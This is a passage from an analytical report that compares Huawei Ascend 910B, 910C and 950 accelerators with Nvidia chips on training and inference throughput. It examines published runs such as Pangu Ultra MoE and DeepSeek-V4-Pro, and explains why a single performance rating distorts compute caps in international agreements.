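| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 1,152 910B2s | – | 44.2% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion (39 billion) | about 4,000, later about 6,000 910Bs | 18.9% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (a small part) | 910Cs in a CloudMatrix384 | 11.67% | 34.22% |

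Huawei trained both Pangu models from scratch. China Telecom's cloud company ran the Llama test, and a team in Shenzhen further trained DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro model.

### Dense models on the 910B

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes training a dense model on 13.2 trillion tokens. Each chip had 64 GB of memory, which matches the larger 910B variants. The team first cut pipeline idle time, when groups of chips wait for one another's work, from 30.45% to 6.8% by giving each chip six smaller blocks of layers. Load balancing brought MFU to about 43%. Fused kernels, which overlap matrix multiplication with communication, and better handling of long texts then raised it above 52%.

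That is higher than the roughly 38% that Karfakis and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. But *Pangu Ultra* reports utilization without tokens per second, so no one can check how the team calculated that figure.

ctyun, China Telecom's cloud company, gives both numbers, and for the same model that Meta trained. On 1,152 910B2s, each chip processed 61.96 tokens per second. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 151 TFLOP/s, against about 375 for each of Meta's H100s. The training ratio is therefore 0.40, slightly above the 910B2's 0.38 share of the H100's peak compute.

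Meta's cluster was 14 times as large, which biases the comparison in favor of the Ascend chip. In a separate test on a smaller model, ctyun found that going from 1,024 to 9,216 chips lowered throughput per chip by 10%, from 408 to 367 tokens per second. A similar loss on Llama would lower the ratio to about 0.36. The company sells time on these chips and so has an incentive to publish its best run, but on a dense model the 910B2 still seems to train about as fast as expected from its specifications.

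### A mixture-of-experts model at one sixth of an H800

Pangu Ultra MoE is much closer in design to DeepSeek-V3 than to Llama. Both have 61 layers and 256 experts of the same size, activate 8 of those experts per token, and use multi-head latent attention. Pangu's layers are slightly wider because Huawei's simulator predicted that this would suit the 910B.

The first runs, on about 4,000 chips, reached 18.9% MFU and 0.61 million tokens per second. After tuning, about 6,000 chips reached 30.0% and 1.46 million. *Pangu Ultra MoE* breaks down the MFU gain relative to the baseline. Recalculating or moving selected data, instead of recalculating whole layers, raised MFU by 15.8%. Overlapping communication with computation brought the total gain to 28.6%, fixing delays in the host processors, which issue instructions to the accelerators, brought it to 49.2%, and fused operators brought it to 58.7%.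 About a third of the total gain came from fixing the host-processor delays, which had left the Ascend chips idle.

Each copy of the model occupied 128 chips, so "6K" most likely means 48 copies, or 6,144 chips. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 then runs as follows:

1. Pangu's 1.46 million tokens per second, divided by 6,144, is 238 per chip.
2. DeepSeek's technical report gives 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which is 1,543 tokens per second per chip.
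3. The quotient is 0.154.
4. Pangu uses 39 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, so each Pangu token takes about 5% more arithmetic. Adjusting for this gives 0.16, or about one sixth.

Before tuning, the same calculation gives 0.10.

The ratio of one sixth is far below the ratio of peak performance, which is 0.32 to 0.40 for the 64 GB variants of the 910B against the H800. DeepSeek's use of FP8 explains some of the difference. If FP8 made its training 1.43 times as fast, as in the earlier worked example, the ratio would be 0.23 with BF16 on both sides. Pangu's cluster was also about three times the size of DeepSeek's, which had 2,048 H800s.

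Huawei said that less than a month of further software work had raised pre-training MFU from 30% to 41% on a cluster of about ten thousand cards, according to Huanqiu (2025), a Chinese news site. If Huawei measured this on the same chip and in the same way, the ratio against DeepSeek's FP8 run would rise to 0.22.

### Pangu's missing half

Pangu's reported throughput doesn't match its reported MFU. At six operations per active parameter per token, 238 tokens per second per chip is 56 TFLOP/s. If that is 30.0% of the chip's peak, the peak is 185 TFLOP/s, or 190 if the cluster had exactly 6,000 chips. The published peak of a 910B2 is 376 TFLOP/s, about twice as much.

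A misprint in the throughput is unlikely. The earlier run, on 4,096 chips, implies a peak of 184, so whatever causes the mismatch affected both runs equally. The paper's other figures also support the 1.46 million tokens per second. Its figures for pipeline idle time, 18.98% and 10.49%, both fit the standard formula if each copy of the model processed 64 micro-batches per step. With two sequences per micro-batch and 48 copies, each step contained 6,144 sequences and took 17.20 seconds. At 1.46 million tokens per second, that is 4,087 tokens per sequence, almost exactly the common length of 4,096.

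The same six-operation rule implies a peak of 341 TFLOP/s for the chip in ctyun's Llama run, within 10% of the published figure, so the method of calculation isn't the problem either.

The Pangu team may have counted more operations per token than the six-operation rule does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for MFU that also counts the attention calculation, which adds 10% for Pangu's dimensions and sequences of 4,096 tokens. Latent attention has wider heads than the formula assumes, so the addition could be about 26% if Pangu's heads are the same size as DeepSeek's. The multi-token prediction layer adds a few percent more, and He and colleagues count such a layer in their MFU for the 1-billion-parameter model. Including all of these operations raises the implied peak to about 240 TFLOP/s.

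That still leaves a gap of about a quarter for the slowest 64 GB variant, the 910B3, and a larger one for the others. Counting recomputed operations would narrow the gap further, but MFU excludes them. The discrepancy remains unresolved, though the team might also have divided by a lower peak than the published one.

The two methods of estimating the training ratio give very different answers. Multiplying the stated MFU of 30.0% by a peak of 376 TFLOP/s gives 113 TFLOP/s, or about one third of an H800. Dividing tokens by chips gives one sixth. The second method is better here because the two models are so alike and it requires no assumption about peak compute or what counts as an operation. A ratio based only on stated MFU can therefore be wrong by about a factor of two, and the best evidence for the 910C is of that kind.

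### What slowed DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 910C

*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute to adapt DeepSeek's V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The team retrained all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro on 910Cs in CloudMatrix384. A secondary account, China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode*, places the work in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, in June 2026. It mentions only one supernode, so the cluster probably had no more than 384 chips.

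With an open-source recipe, MFU was 11.67% because of the time spent on communication. In a profile of one training step, communication kernels took 40.76 seconds, or 52.2% of total kernel run time.

| Reason for communicating | Seconds | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Combining results within layers, and sharing gradients and parameters | 19.71 | 25.2% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 14.95 | 19.2% |
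| Sending tokens to experts and back | 5.91 | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.18 | 0.2% |

Sending tokens to experts took only a small part of the total because the supernode's links are fast, although it is usually the main worry with mixture-of-experts models. Much of the pipeline time was spent waiting. A chip that is ready to receive data runs a communication kernel until the previous stage finishes, so delays from uneven work between stages are counted as communication. The 52.2% also includes transfers that ran while the chip was calculating, so it overstates the time lost.

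The backward pass of sparse attention took 16.86% of calculation time, more than any other single operation and more than all the ordinary matrix multiplications combined (12.77%). Sparse attention saves arithmetic by relating each token to only a selection of earlier ones. In the backward pass, the chip has to gather those scattered tokens from memory, calculate their gradients and write them back. The arithmetic units were idle for most of this operation. Another gradient operation, for the part of the model that selects the tokens, took 5.52%. Inference never performs these two operations, which together took more than a fifth of calculation time.

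The rest of the time was split among many short operations. One step launched 206,503 calculation kernels, of which 58% finished in under 20 microseconds. The chip converted values between number formats 40,063 times, which took 6% of calculation time and did no useful arithmetic.

The team then split attention layers across two devices instead of four and overlapped more communication with computation. An AI agent rewrote the slowest kernels, which made the backward pass of sparse attention 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. Fusing chains of small operations gave larger speedups, up to 8.9 times for one activation function. MFU rose to 34.22%, almost three times the starting figure, on the same hardware.

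China Telecom had similar trouble with sparse attention. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on 8,192 910Cs. In tests on 1,024 devices with sequences of 262,144 tokens, engineers cut the time per step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds. The largest single saving, 15.2%, came from running the backward pass of the token selector after each layer so that the chip could free its memory sooner.

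The best configuration processed about 171,000 tokens per second. This figure is not comparable with DeepSeek-V3's, because sparse attention and its token selector took 64% of the calculation time in a layer's forward pass at this length, and the six-operation rule leaves out nearly all of that work.

### From 0.25 to 0.75 on the same chip

Converting the V4-Pro utilization into a training ratio requires knowing which peak throughput the Shenzhen team divided by. The team's "910C NPU" has 64 GB of memory, and another of its runs used 128 NPUs in 8 servers, or 16 per server. Both facts are consistent with each "NPU" being one die of a two-die 910C. If the team had divided one die's throughput by the whole package's peak, its reported MFU would be half the correct value.

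In the profile, multiplying each major operation's running time by the share of that time in which the matrix unit was busy gives about 8.6 seconds of matrix arithmetic per step. That is 11% of the 78 seconds of total kernel time, close to the starting MFU of 11.67%. Measuring one die's work against a whole package's peak would have given about 5.5%. The team therefore almost certainly compared a die's throughput with a die's peak, or a package's throughput with a package's peak.

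Assuming the peak of 752 TFLOP/s used in Huawei's inference results, the 910C delivered 88 TFLOP/s before tuning and 257 after. The H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 delivered 343 TFLOP/s each. The table compares these results with the others, including those for the mixture-of-experts model that Sun and colleagues trained on 384 910Cs.

| Ascend run | TFLOP/s per Ascend chip | Nvidia run | TFLOP/s per Nvidia chip | Training ratio |
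|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 910B2 | 151 | Llama 3.1 405B, H100 | 375 | 0.40 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 910B, before tuning | 35 | DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 343 | 0.10 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 910B, after tuning | 56 | DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 343 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 910C, before tuning | 88 | DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 343 | 0.26 |
| Sun and colleagues' 505-billion-parameter model, 910C | 135 | DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 343 | 0.39 |
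| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 910C, after tuning | 257 | DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 343 | 0.75 |

The V4-Pro ratios range from 0.24 to 0.27 before tuning and from 0.70 to 0.80 after it, depending on which published peak is used for the 910C (706 to 800 TFLOP/s).

The 0.75 is the least certain figure in the table. It compares post-training with pre-training, a sparse-attention model with one that attends to every token, and a few hundred chips with 2,048. It also relies on stated MFU, and using stated MFU for Pangu would have doubled that model's ratio. The MFU before tuning fits the profile, but the MFU after tuning is harder to reconstruct. A threefold speedup means cutting 78 seconds of kernel time to the equivalent of about 27, but the fused operations that *SLAI T-Rex* lists saved less than 7. Better overlap and the new division of the model would have to account for most of the remaining savings. That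 is possible, since communication adds no time when it runs entirely during computation, but 0.75 is best treated as an upper estimate for large mixture-of-experts training in 2026.

In Huawei's tests, the 910C's inference ratio in decode was 0.84 against DeepSeek's H800 profile. Dividing 0.84 by the training ratios gives a divergence of 1.1 with the tuned V4-Pro software, 2.2 with Sun and colleagues' run and more than 3 with the open-source recipe. Most of the apparent difference between training and inference on the 910C may therefore reflect how much work engineers have put into each.

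### Finishing a run

MFU is usually measured while a cluster is working, so it leaves out the time lost to failures and restarts. The training ratios above are too high if Ascend clusters lose more of their time this way than Nvidia clusters do.

No Ascend team has published enough to show how much time its runs lost. *Pangu Ultra* reports training on 13.2 trillion tokens without any loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error that can ruin a run). The team credits this to the model's design, and the result doesn't show how often chips broke down. The Shenzhen team completed 800 steps on the smaller V4-Flash with none skipped or invalid, but it used only 128 devices.

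The largest training run on Chinese chips produced LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the food-delivery company Meituan. Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators but hasn't named the chip. Cunningham (2026) points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Meituan described the chip as having less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. That leaves a 910B or a similar chip from another Chinese company, so LongCat may not be an Ascend run.

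Meituan says the run finished without rolling back to an earlier copy of the model or hitting an unrecoverable jump in the model's error. It also describes safeguards such as detecting random memory errors. It doesn't disclose the figures needed to calculate a training ratio: how long the run took, its utilization, how often machines failed, and how much time went to saving and recovery.

LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham assumes 910B-class chips, 30% MFU and a cluster that made progress 40% to 75% of the time, and arrives at a central estimate of 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would then have averaged 68 TFLOP/s including lost time, or 0.20 times the average for DeepSeek's H800s.

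Cunningham took the 30% from Pangu Ultra MoE, so this is not independent support for the one-sixth figure. Pangu's measured throughput was half what 30% of the published peak would give. At that throughput, training LongCat would have taken roughly twice as long. However, Cunningham finds 1.7 million chip-days consistent with Meituan's own report, so LongCat's software may have been better than Pangu's.

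Huawei has separately claimed a 70% cut in daily training failures and a 1.5-fold rise in hardware utilization, but Cunningham notes that it gave no baseline for either. A cluster that went from ten failures a day to three would still be far less reliable than one that went from one to 0.3.

LongCat shows that Chinese accelerators can finish a very large pre-training run, and China Telecom's 8,192-chip cluster shows that Ascend chips in particular can handle large runs. A compute cap that gave Ascend chips no weight in training would therefore be a mistake, however much slower they are than Nvidia's.

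### Why DeepSeek kept Nvidia for training

The best-known evidence against using Ascend for large training runs is DeepSeek's reported failure to train its next model on the chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek then used Nvidia chips for training and Ascend chips for inference. The newspaper attributed the failure to unstable chips, slow links and weak software. It gave no speeds, and neither company has published an account of the attempt.

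Ascend's role in training DeepSeek's next model, V4, is still unclear. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Ascend. According to Cunningham, Reuters later reported that Ascend chips were used for some of the training, but Huawei did not specify which stage in its statement. It could have been pre-training or the later stages, in which a model spends much of its time generating answers for other programs to score, which is closer to inference. Cunningham concludes that the evidence doesn't establish that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware, and that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

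This division of labor is weaker evidence than people often assume that Ascend chips are much worse at training than at inference, because a company short of chips would divide them in the same way even if the difference were small. At the ratios of 0.84 for decode and 0.75 for training, a company with both H800s and 910Cs needs 1.19 910Cs to take over the inference work of one H800. Those 910Cs would have done the training work of only 0.89 H800s, so the swap gains about a tenth of an H800's training capacity. The company should keep swapping until its H800s all train or its 910Cs all serve users, and it would reach the same arrangement if the divergence were 3.

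DeepSeek does seem to have been short of chips. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly put its Huawei allocation at about 16,000 accelerators. If each delivered between 135 and 257 TFLOP/s, the range of the last two 910C results in the table, they could complete a training run of LongCat's size in 28 to 54 uninterrupted days. So the allocation was large enough for serious pre-training. But Cunningham estimates that the same fleet could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current inference demand and much of its post-training, and it couldn't do that work and pre-training at the same time.

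Scarcity explains the events of 2025 less well. If the Financial Times's account is right, DeepSeek had enough chips to attempt the run and had help from Huawei, but still gave up. That points to a weakness in training at the time, probably in reliability and software more than in arithmetic speed. The Shenzhen team's starting point of 11.67% suggests that the publicly available software for training DeepSeek's models was still poor a year later.

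We can't infer much about speed from the companies that do train on Ascend chips either. Huawei makes the chips and can't freely buy Nvidia's. China Telecom is state-owned. According to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), it trained its previous model on 640 Nvidia A100s before moving to a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips. It may have moved because Ascend chips were good enough, because it couldn't get thousands of Nvidia chips, or because the government wanted it to. What companies do with their chips suggests that the divergence is above 1 but doesn't show how large it is.

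## Estimates that rate both workloads on one scale

Several outside estimates cover both training and inference. Cunningham gives the two workloads separate performance ratios, which differ by a factor of about 3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Epoch AI's index of computing power each use one ratio for both.

### Cunningham's ratios for the GB300

Cunningham's summer 2026 article for the newsletter Tech Buzz China compares recent Ascend chips with Nvidia's GB300, a system built on the Blackwell-generation B300 accelerator.

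| What Cunningham compares | Ascend chips per GB300 | Ascend ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 | 0.5 |
| Raw compute and delivered inference | 3–5 | 0.20–0.33 |
| Delivered frontier training | 8–10 | 0.10–0.125 |

The middle row combines the 950DT's raw compute, which is about 0.2 of a GB300's in equivalent number formats, with its inference throughput, which is 0.30 to 0.34 of a GB300's in Cunningham's model of three large language models. The throughput ratio falls between the compute ratio and the memory ratio of 0.5, as the roofline model predicts. Dividing the throughput ratio by the training ratio gives a divergence of 2.4 to 3.4.

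DeepSeek's later test, which put the 950DT at 0.30 to 0.37 of a B200's performance, supports the inference estimate. The B200 is similar enough to the GB300 for this comparison because Blablová and Rahman list the same memory bandwidth for the B200 and B300, and the B200 has only 10% less 16-bit compute.

Cunningham's wider range of three to five chips comes partly from a rougher comparison. In SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s had a capacity of about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. In Cunningham's model, 16,000 Ascend chips have a theoretical capacity of 6.9 trillion tokens a day, or 430 million per chip, which is 0.39 of a GB300's. Allowing for downtime and uneven demand lowers the Ascend total to 3.1–4.8 trillion and the ratio to 0.18–0.27. But that allowance applies only to the Ascend chips, and the benchmark already favored Nvidia because it used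 shorter prompts and software optimized for Nvidia's chips. The lower range therefore probably understates the Ascend chips' relative capacity.

### What the training figure assumes

Cunningham's estimate for LongCat 2.0 used an MFU of 30% and productive time (the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress) of 40% to 75%. A second estimate, for a run the size of Kimi K3, seems to use the same two inputs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses 104 billion parameters per token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the same amount as LongCat.

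The example allows a reader to work backwards to the training ratio:

1. The run takes about 2.4×10²⁵ operations.
2. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would finish it in 49 days, which works out at 113 TFLOP/s per chip with lost time included.
3. The 950DT's 16-bit peak is about 500 TFLOP/s. At 30% MFU and 75% productive time, it would deliver 112.5.
4. The same number of GB300s would need about five days, or 1,110 TFLOP/s per chip. That is 44% of the B300's 16-bit peak of 2,500.
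5. The training ratio is 113 ÷ 1,110, or 0.10.

The 950DT's FP8 peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s fits less well. Applying the same two percentages to it gives a run of 25 days, which is shorter than the best case in Cunningham's range of 33 to 146 days.

On this reading, the chips' peak performance accounts for a factor of five, and utilization and lost time account for a further factor of two. The second factor depends heavily on the assumptions about Nvidia, for which Cunningham gives no inputs. Tech Buzz China says a companion piece in Cunningham's newsletter, *Machine Yearning*, will contain the full method and calculations. Until those inputs are public, the 44% is only an inference from a rounded "five days".

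The training ratio of 0.10 also looks too favorable to Nvidia. DeepSeek's H800s reached about 35% of their 16-bit peak when training V3, even with FP8. If GB300s also reached 35%, the ratio would rise to 0.13.

The Ascend inputs matter more, so the table keeps the GB300 at five days and changes only the assumptions for the 950DT. The first and fourth rows use MFU values that reproduce the ends of Cunningham's range, though the article doesn't state those values.

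| 950DT's MFU | Productive time | Days on 50,000 chips | 950DT ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 40% | 146 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 40% | 93 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 75% | 49 | 0.10 |
| 45% | 75% | 33 | 0.15 |
| 44% of peak overall, as on the GB300 | – | 25 | 0.20 |

Cunningham's own range of days therefore corresponds to between 7 and 29 Ascend chips per GB300, a much wider range than the stated 8 to 10. The 30% MFU figure comes from Pangu Ultra MoE and may also be too high, because that run's token count implies only about 15%. At 15% MFU and 75% productive time, the ratio would be 0.05.

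In the model, the size of the cluster does not change the number of chip-days a run needs. Cunningham gives 27,000 chips for a 90-day run and 81,000 for a 30-day run, and both come to about 2.4 million chip-days. In practice, larger clusters lose some throughput per chip.

Cunningham also applies the range of 8 to 10 to the 910C, which is hard to reconcile with the article's own figures for raw compute. By those figures, a Blackwell chip has about three times the 16-bit compute of a 910C, but 4.5 to 5.1 times that of a 950-series chip. If both Ascend chips used the same share of their peak compute, the 910C would train about 1.5 times as fast as the 950DT. The 910C's older software or slower links could cancel that lead, but the article doesn't show that they do.

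### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

At a closed meeting with investors, Liang said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators and equated them with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips, which makes one Ascend chip worth 0.25 of an Nvidia chip. He used the same ratio for training. In *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026) quote him as saying that a model the size of the world's largest would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s to train.

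For inference, a ratio of 0.25 is reasonable and even slightly low. DeepSeek's test gave 0.30 to 0.37, and Cunningham calls four to one a sensible planning ratio for services optimized for Ascend.

For training, 0.25 is probably too high. The 950's 16-bit peak is 0.20 of a B300's, so to reach 0.25 the Ascend chip would have to use a 25% larger share of its peak than the Nvidia chip does. Cunningham estimates that it uses about half as large a share. By that estimate, replacing 50,000 GB300s would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend chips.

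Liang probably didn't base the training figure on a large run. According to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. The meeting took place in May, so his figure for 200,000 chips was a planning estimate for hardware that DeepSeek didn't yet have in quantity.

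The transcript, which leaked in July, is probably genuine. 李 and 温 obtained a copy, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed its contents to them. DeepSeek hadn't answered their questions when they published. The company then suspended its second funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*), which it probably wouldn't have done if the transcript were forged.

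Individual words in the transcript are less reliable. The sentence about 200,000 chips refers to a model as large as "AI", probably because a company's name dropped out. A number could also have been misheard. But Liang gives the four-to-one ratio in two separate pairs of numbers and also states it directly, so it is unlikely to be a transcription error. It is still unclear how he arrived at the ratio, since he gives no model, number format or speed per user.

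### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak FP8 rate by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. The Ascend 950 has a peak of about 1,000 TFLOP/s, so it counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents. The 910C doesn't support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit peak by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. The result is between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on which of the usual published peaks is used.

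Huawei's newer chip, the 950, therefore counts for about a third less than the older 910C, mainly because it is smaller. The 910C has two compute dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because it now depends more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose process leaves more defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one.

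The ratio also depends on the number format. Against the B300, the 950's ratio is 0.20 at 16 bits and 0.15 at 4 bits, where Epoch AI lists peaks of 2,000 TFLOP/s for the 950 and 13,500 for the B300. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so an index based on the H100 can't compare another chip with it at 4 bits.

The main index excludes memory bandwidth. The 950PR and 950DT both count as 0.51 because they share a compute die, although the DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI counts bandwidth separately, dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's. It publishes that count only for Ascend chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, but the same calculation can also be applied to its whole estimate of Huawei's 2026 production.

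| Chip | Estimated 2026 production | H100s per chip, by compute | H100s per chip, by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 910C | 430,000 | about 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Total in H100s | – | about 880,000 | about 1.15 million |

Huawei's output is thus about 30% larger when measured by bandwidth than by compute, and output of the 950DT alone is more than twice as large. The choice of measure matters even more in Epoch AI's comparison of total production. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, but only 71 times as much bandwidth.

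The index gives a chip the same value whether it trains models or runs them, so the divergence is 1 by design. That is acceptable for Epoch AI's purpose of tracking how much hardware a company makes, but it doesn't show that chips compare the same way in both workloads. The index also leaves out software, which can matter more than the differences between chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of a GB300 rack in which one serving program delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another delivered 9,228, at about the same speed per user.

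Converting a workload result into raw compute can also introduce errors. Blablová and Rahman start from a rumor that a 910C reaches 60% of an H100's performance and take 60% of the H100's peak. They get 593 TFLOP/s, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. But the rumor concerned inference, and an H100 doesn't reach its peak in real work. In the same note they cite tests in which H100s managed 700 to 750 TFLOP/s on large matrix multiplications. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450 TFLOP/s, so even if the rumor were right and applied to arithmetic, their figure would be about a third too high.

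### The ratios side by side

The table below combines these estimates with the main measurements. An inference ratio marked "borrowed" comes from Huawei's tests of DeepSeek-R1 on 256 910Cs, because the team in that row measured only training. A single number in the scale column refers to the Ascend side.

| Source | Ascend chip | Nvidia baseline | Number format, Ascend / Nvidia | Scale in chips, Ascend / Nvidia | Training ratio | Inference ratio | Divergence |
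|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 910C | H100 | BF16 for training, 8-bit for inference | On paper | 0.76 | 0.76–0.96 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Epoch AI | 910C | H100 | 16-bit | On paper | 0.76–0.81 | Same | 1, by design |
| Zuo and colleagues | 910C | H100 | INT8 / FP8 | 256 | – | 0.89–0.90 | – |
| Tom's Hardware and others, second-hand | 910C | H100 | Not stated | Not stated | – | 0.60 | – |
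| Sun and colleagues against He and colleagues, optimized software | 910C | H100 | BF16 | 64 / 8 | 0.67 | 0.90, borrowed | 1.3 |
| The same teams, versions of Megatron | 910C | H100 | BF16 | 64 / 8 | 0.52 | 0.90, borrowed | 1.7 |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, after tuning | 910C | H800 | BF16 / mostly FP8 | Probably up to 384 / 2,048 | 0.75 | 0.84, borrowed | 1.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, mixture-of-experts model | 910C | H800 | BF16 / mostly FP8 | 384 / 2,048 | 0.39 | 0.84, borrowed | 2.2 |
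| *SLAI T-Rex*, before tuning | 910C | H800 | BF16 / mostly FP8 | Probably up to 384 / 2,048 | 0.26 | 0.84, borrowed | 3.2 |
| He and colleagues | Probably 910B3 | H100 | BF16 | 2 / 2 | 0.29 | – | – |
| ctyun | 910B2 | H100 | BF16 | 1,152 / 16,384 | 0.40 | – | – |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, after tuning | 910B | H800 | BF16 / mostly FP8 | About 6,000 / 2,048 | 0.16 | – | – |
| DeepSeek's test | 950DT | B200 | Same settings | 64 / 64 | – | 0.30–0.37 | – |
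| Cunningham | 950DT | GB300 | Not stated; 16-bit fits for training | 50,000 / 50,000, modeled | 0.10–0.125 | 0.30–0.34 | 2.4–3.4 |
| Liang | 950 | GB300 | Not stated | Planning figure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Epoch AI | 950 | H100 | FP8 | On paper | 0.51 | Same | 1, by design |

For the 910C, the divergence ranges from 1.1 with tuned training software to 3.2 with an open-source recipe. The two *SLAI T-Rex* rows are the best pair to compare because they use the same chip, model and Nvidia baseline. The change in software alone almost tripled the training ratio and brought the divergence close to 1.

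Comparing either of those rows with Sun and colleagues' mixture-of-experts run is less reliable. The chip and the baseline match, but the models differ and the teams may count operations differently. The 0.39 shows that the untuned result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show how much of the gap to 0.75 came from better engineering.

The table puts the 910C at 0.90 of an H100 in inference and the newer 950DT at about 0.3 of Blackwell chips. Most of that drop comes from the change in Nvidia baseline rather than from a difference between the Ascend chips. The 910C also had only 0.31 of a Blackwell chip's decode throughput in June 2025.

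Cunningham's training estimate needs the same conversion. A 950DT delivering 113 TFLOP/s would have 0.33 times the throughput of each H800 that trained DeepSeek-V3, which is between the 910C's ratios of 0.26 and 0.39. That is plausible for a chip with about two-thirds of the 910C's 16-bit peak, so Cunningham's 0.10 doesn't contradict the earlier results as sharply as it seems to. The 0.10 also includes time lost to failures, which the MFU-based ratios leave out.

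Much of the gap between the 910B and the 910C comes from the chips themselves, since the 910C has roughly twice the peak compute. The 910B's lowest ratio is for a mixture-of-experts model compared with an FP8 run, while its 0.40 ratio is for a dense model with both sides in BF16, so the two shouldn't be averaged into a rating for the 910B.

In the available measurements, scale has had a smaller effect than the threefold gain from tuning. China Telecom's cloud company got 10% less throughput per chip with 9,216 chips than with 1,024, and MindSpeed's utilization on a small model fell by 16% between 2 and 32 devices. These measurements are little help in estimating losses from breakdowns in runs of several months, which could be much larger on a badly maintained cluster.

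The highest divergence for the 910C also reflects unequal effort, because it divides an inference result from Huawei's own specialists by a training result from software that nobody had yet tuned. An ordinary user would probably get worse inference performance than those specialists. If that user's inference ratio were 0.45 to 0.75, the rough guess based on Huawei's data, the divergence with untuned training would be about 1.7 to 2.9. When experts tune both workloads, it is 1.1 to 1.3. A figure above 3 applies to an operator who has mastered inference on Ascend but not training, which is roughly where DeepSeek seems to have been in 2025.

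## What a single ratio does to a compute cap

Suppose two states agree that each may hold one million H100-equivalents, and one fills its allowance with H100s and the other with 910Cs. Suppose also that a 910C does 0.85 of an H100's inference work, which is close to Huawei's measurements. For training, suppose it does 0.25 of an H100's work before tuning and 0.75 after, which is close to the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The divergence, which is the inference ratio divided by the training ratio, is then 3.4 before tuning and 1.13 after.

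A rating of 0.85 lets the second state hold about 1.18 million 910Cs. These can do as much inference as the first state's million H100s but, with untuned training software, only as much training as 0.29 million H100s. A rating of 0.25 lets it hold 4 million 910Cs, which can do as much training as the first state's H100s with the same software, and as much inference as 3.4 million H100s. The last two columns of the table below show what each fleet could do if it did only training or only inference.

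| 910C's training ratio | Rating per 910C | 910Cs allowed, millions | Inference, millions of H100s | Training, millions of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 (geometric mean) | 2.17 | 1.84 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 (geometric mean) | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

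### Why no rating removes the error

Inference capacity is 3.4 times training capacity in each of the first three rows and 1.13 times in each of the last three. Under a cap C, a rating of r allows C ÷ r chips. Their inference capacity is C × (inference ratio ÷ r) and their training capacity is C × (training ratio ÷ r). Dividing the first by the second cancels C and r and leaves the inference ratio divided by the training ratio, which is the divergence. By choosing r, the negotiators can decide how much of the error falls on each kind of work, but the total error depends only on the chips and their software.

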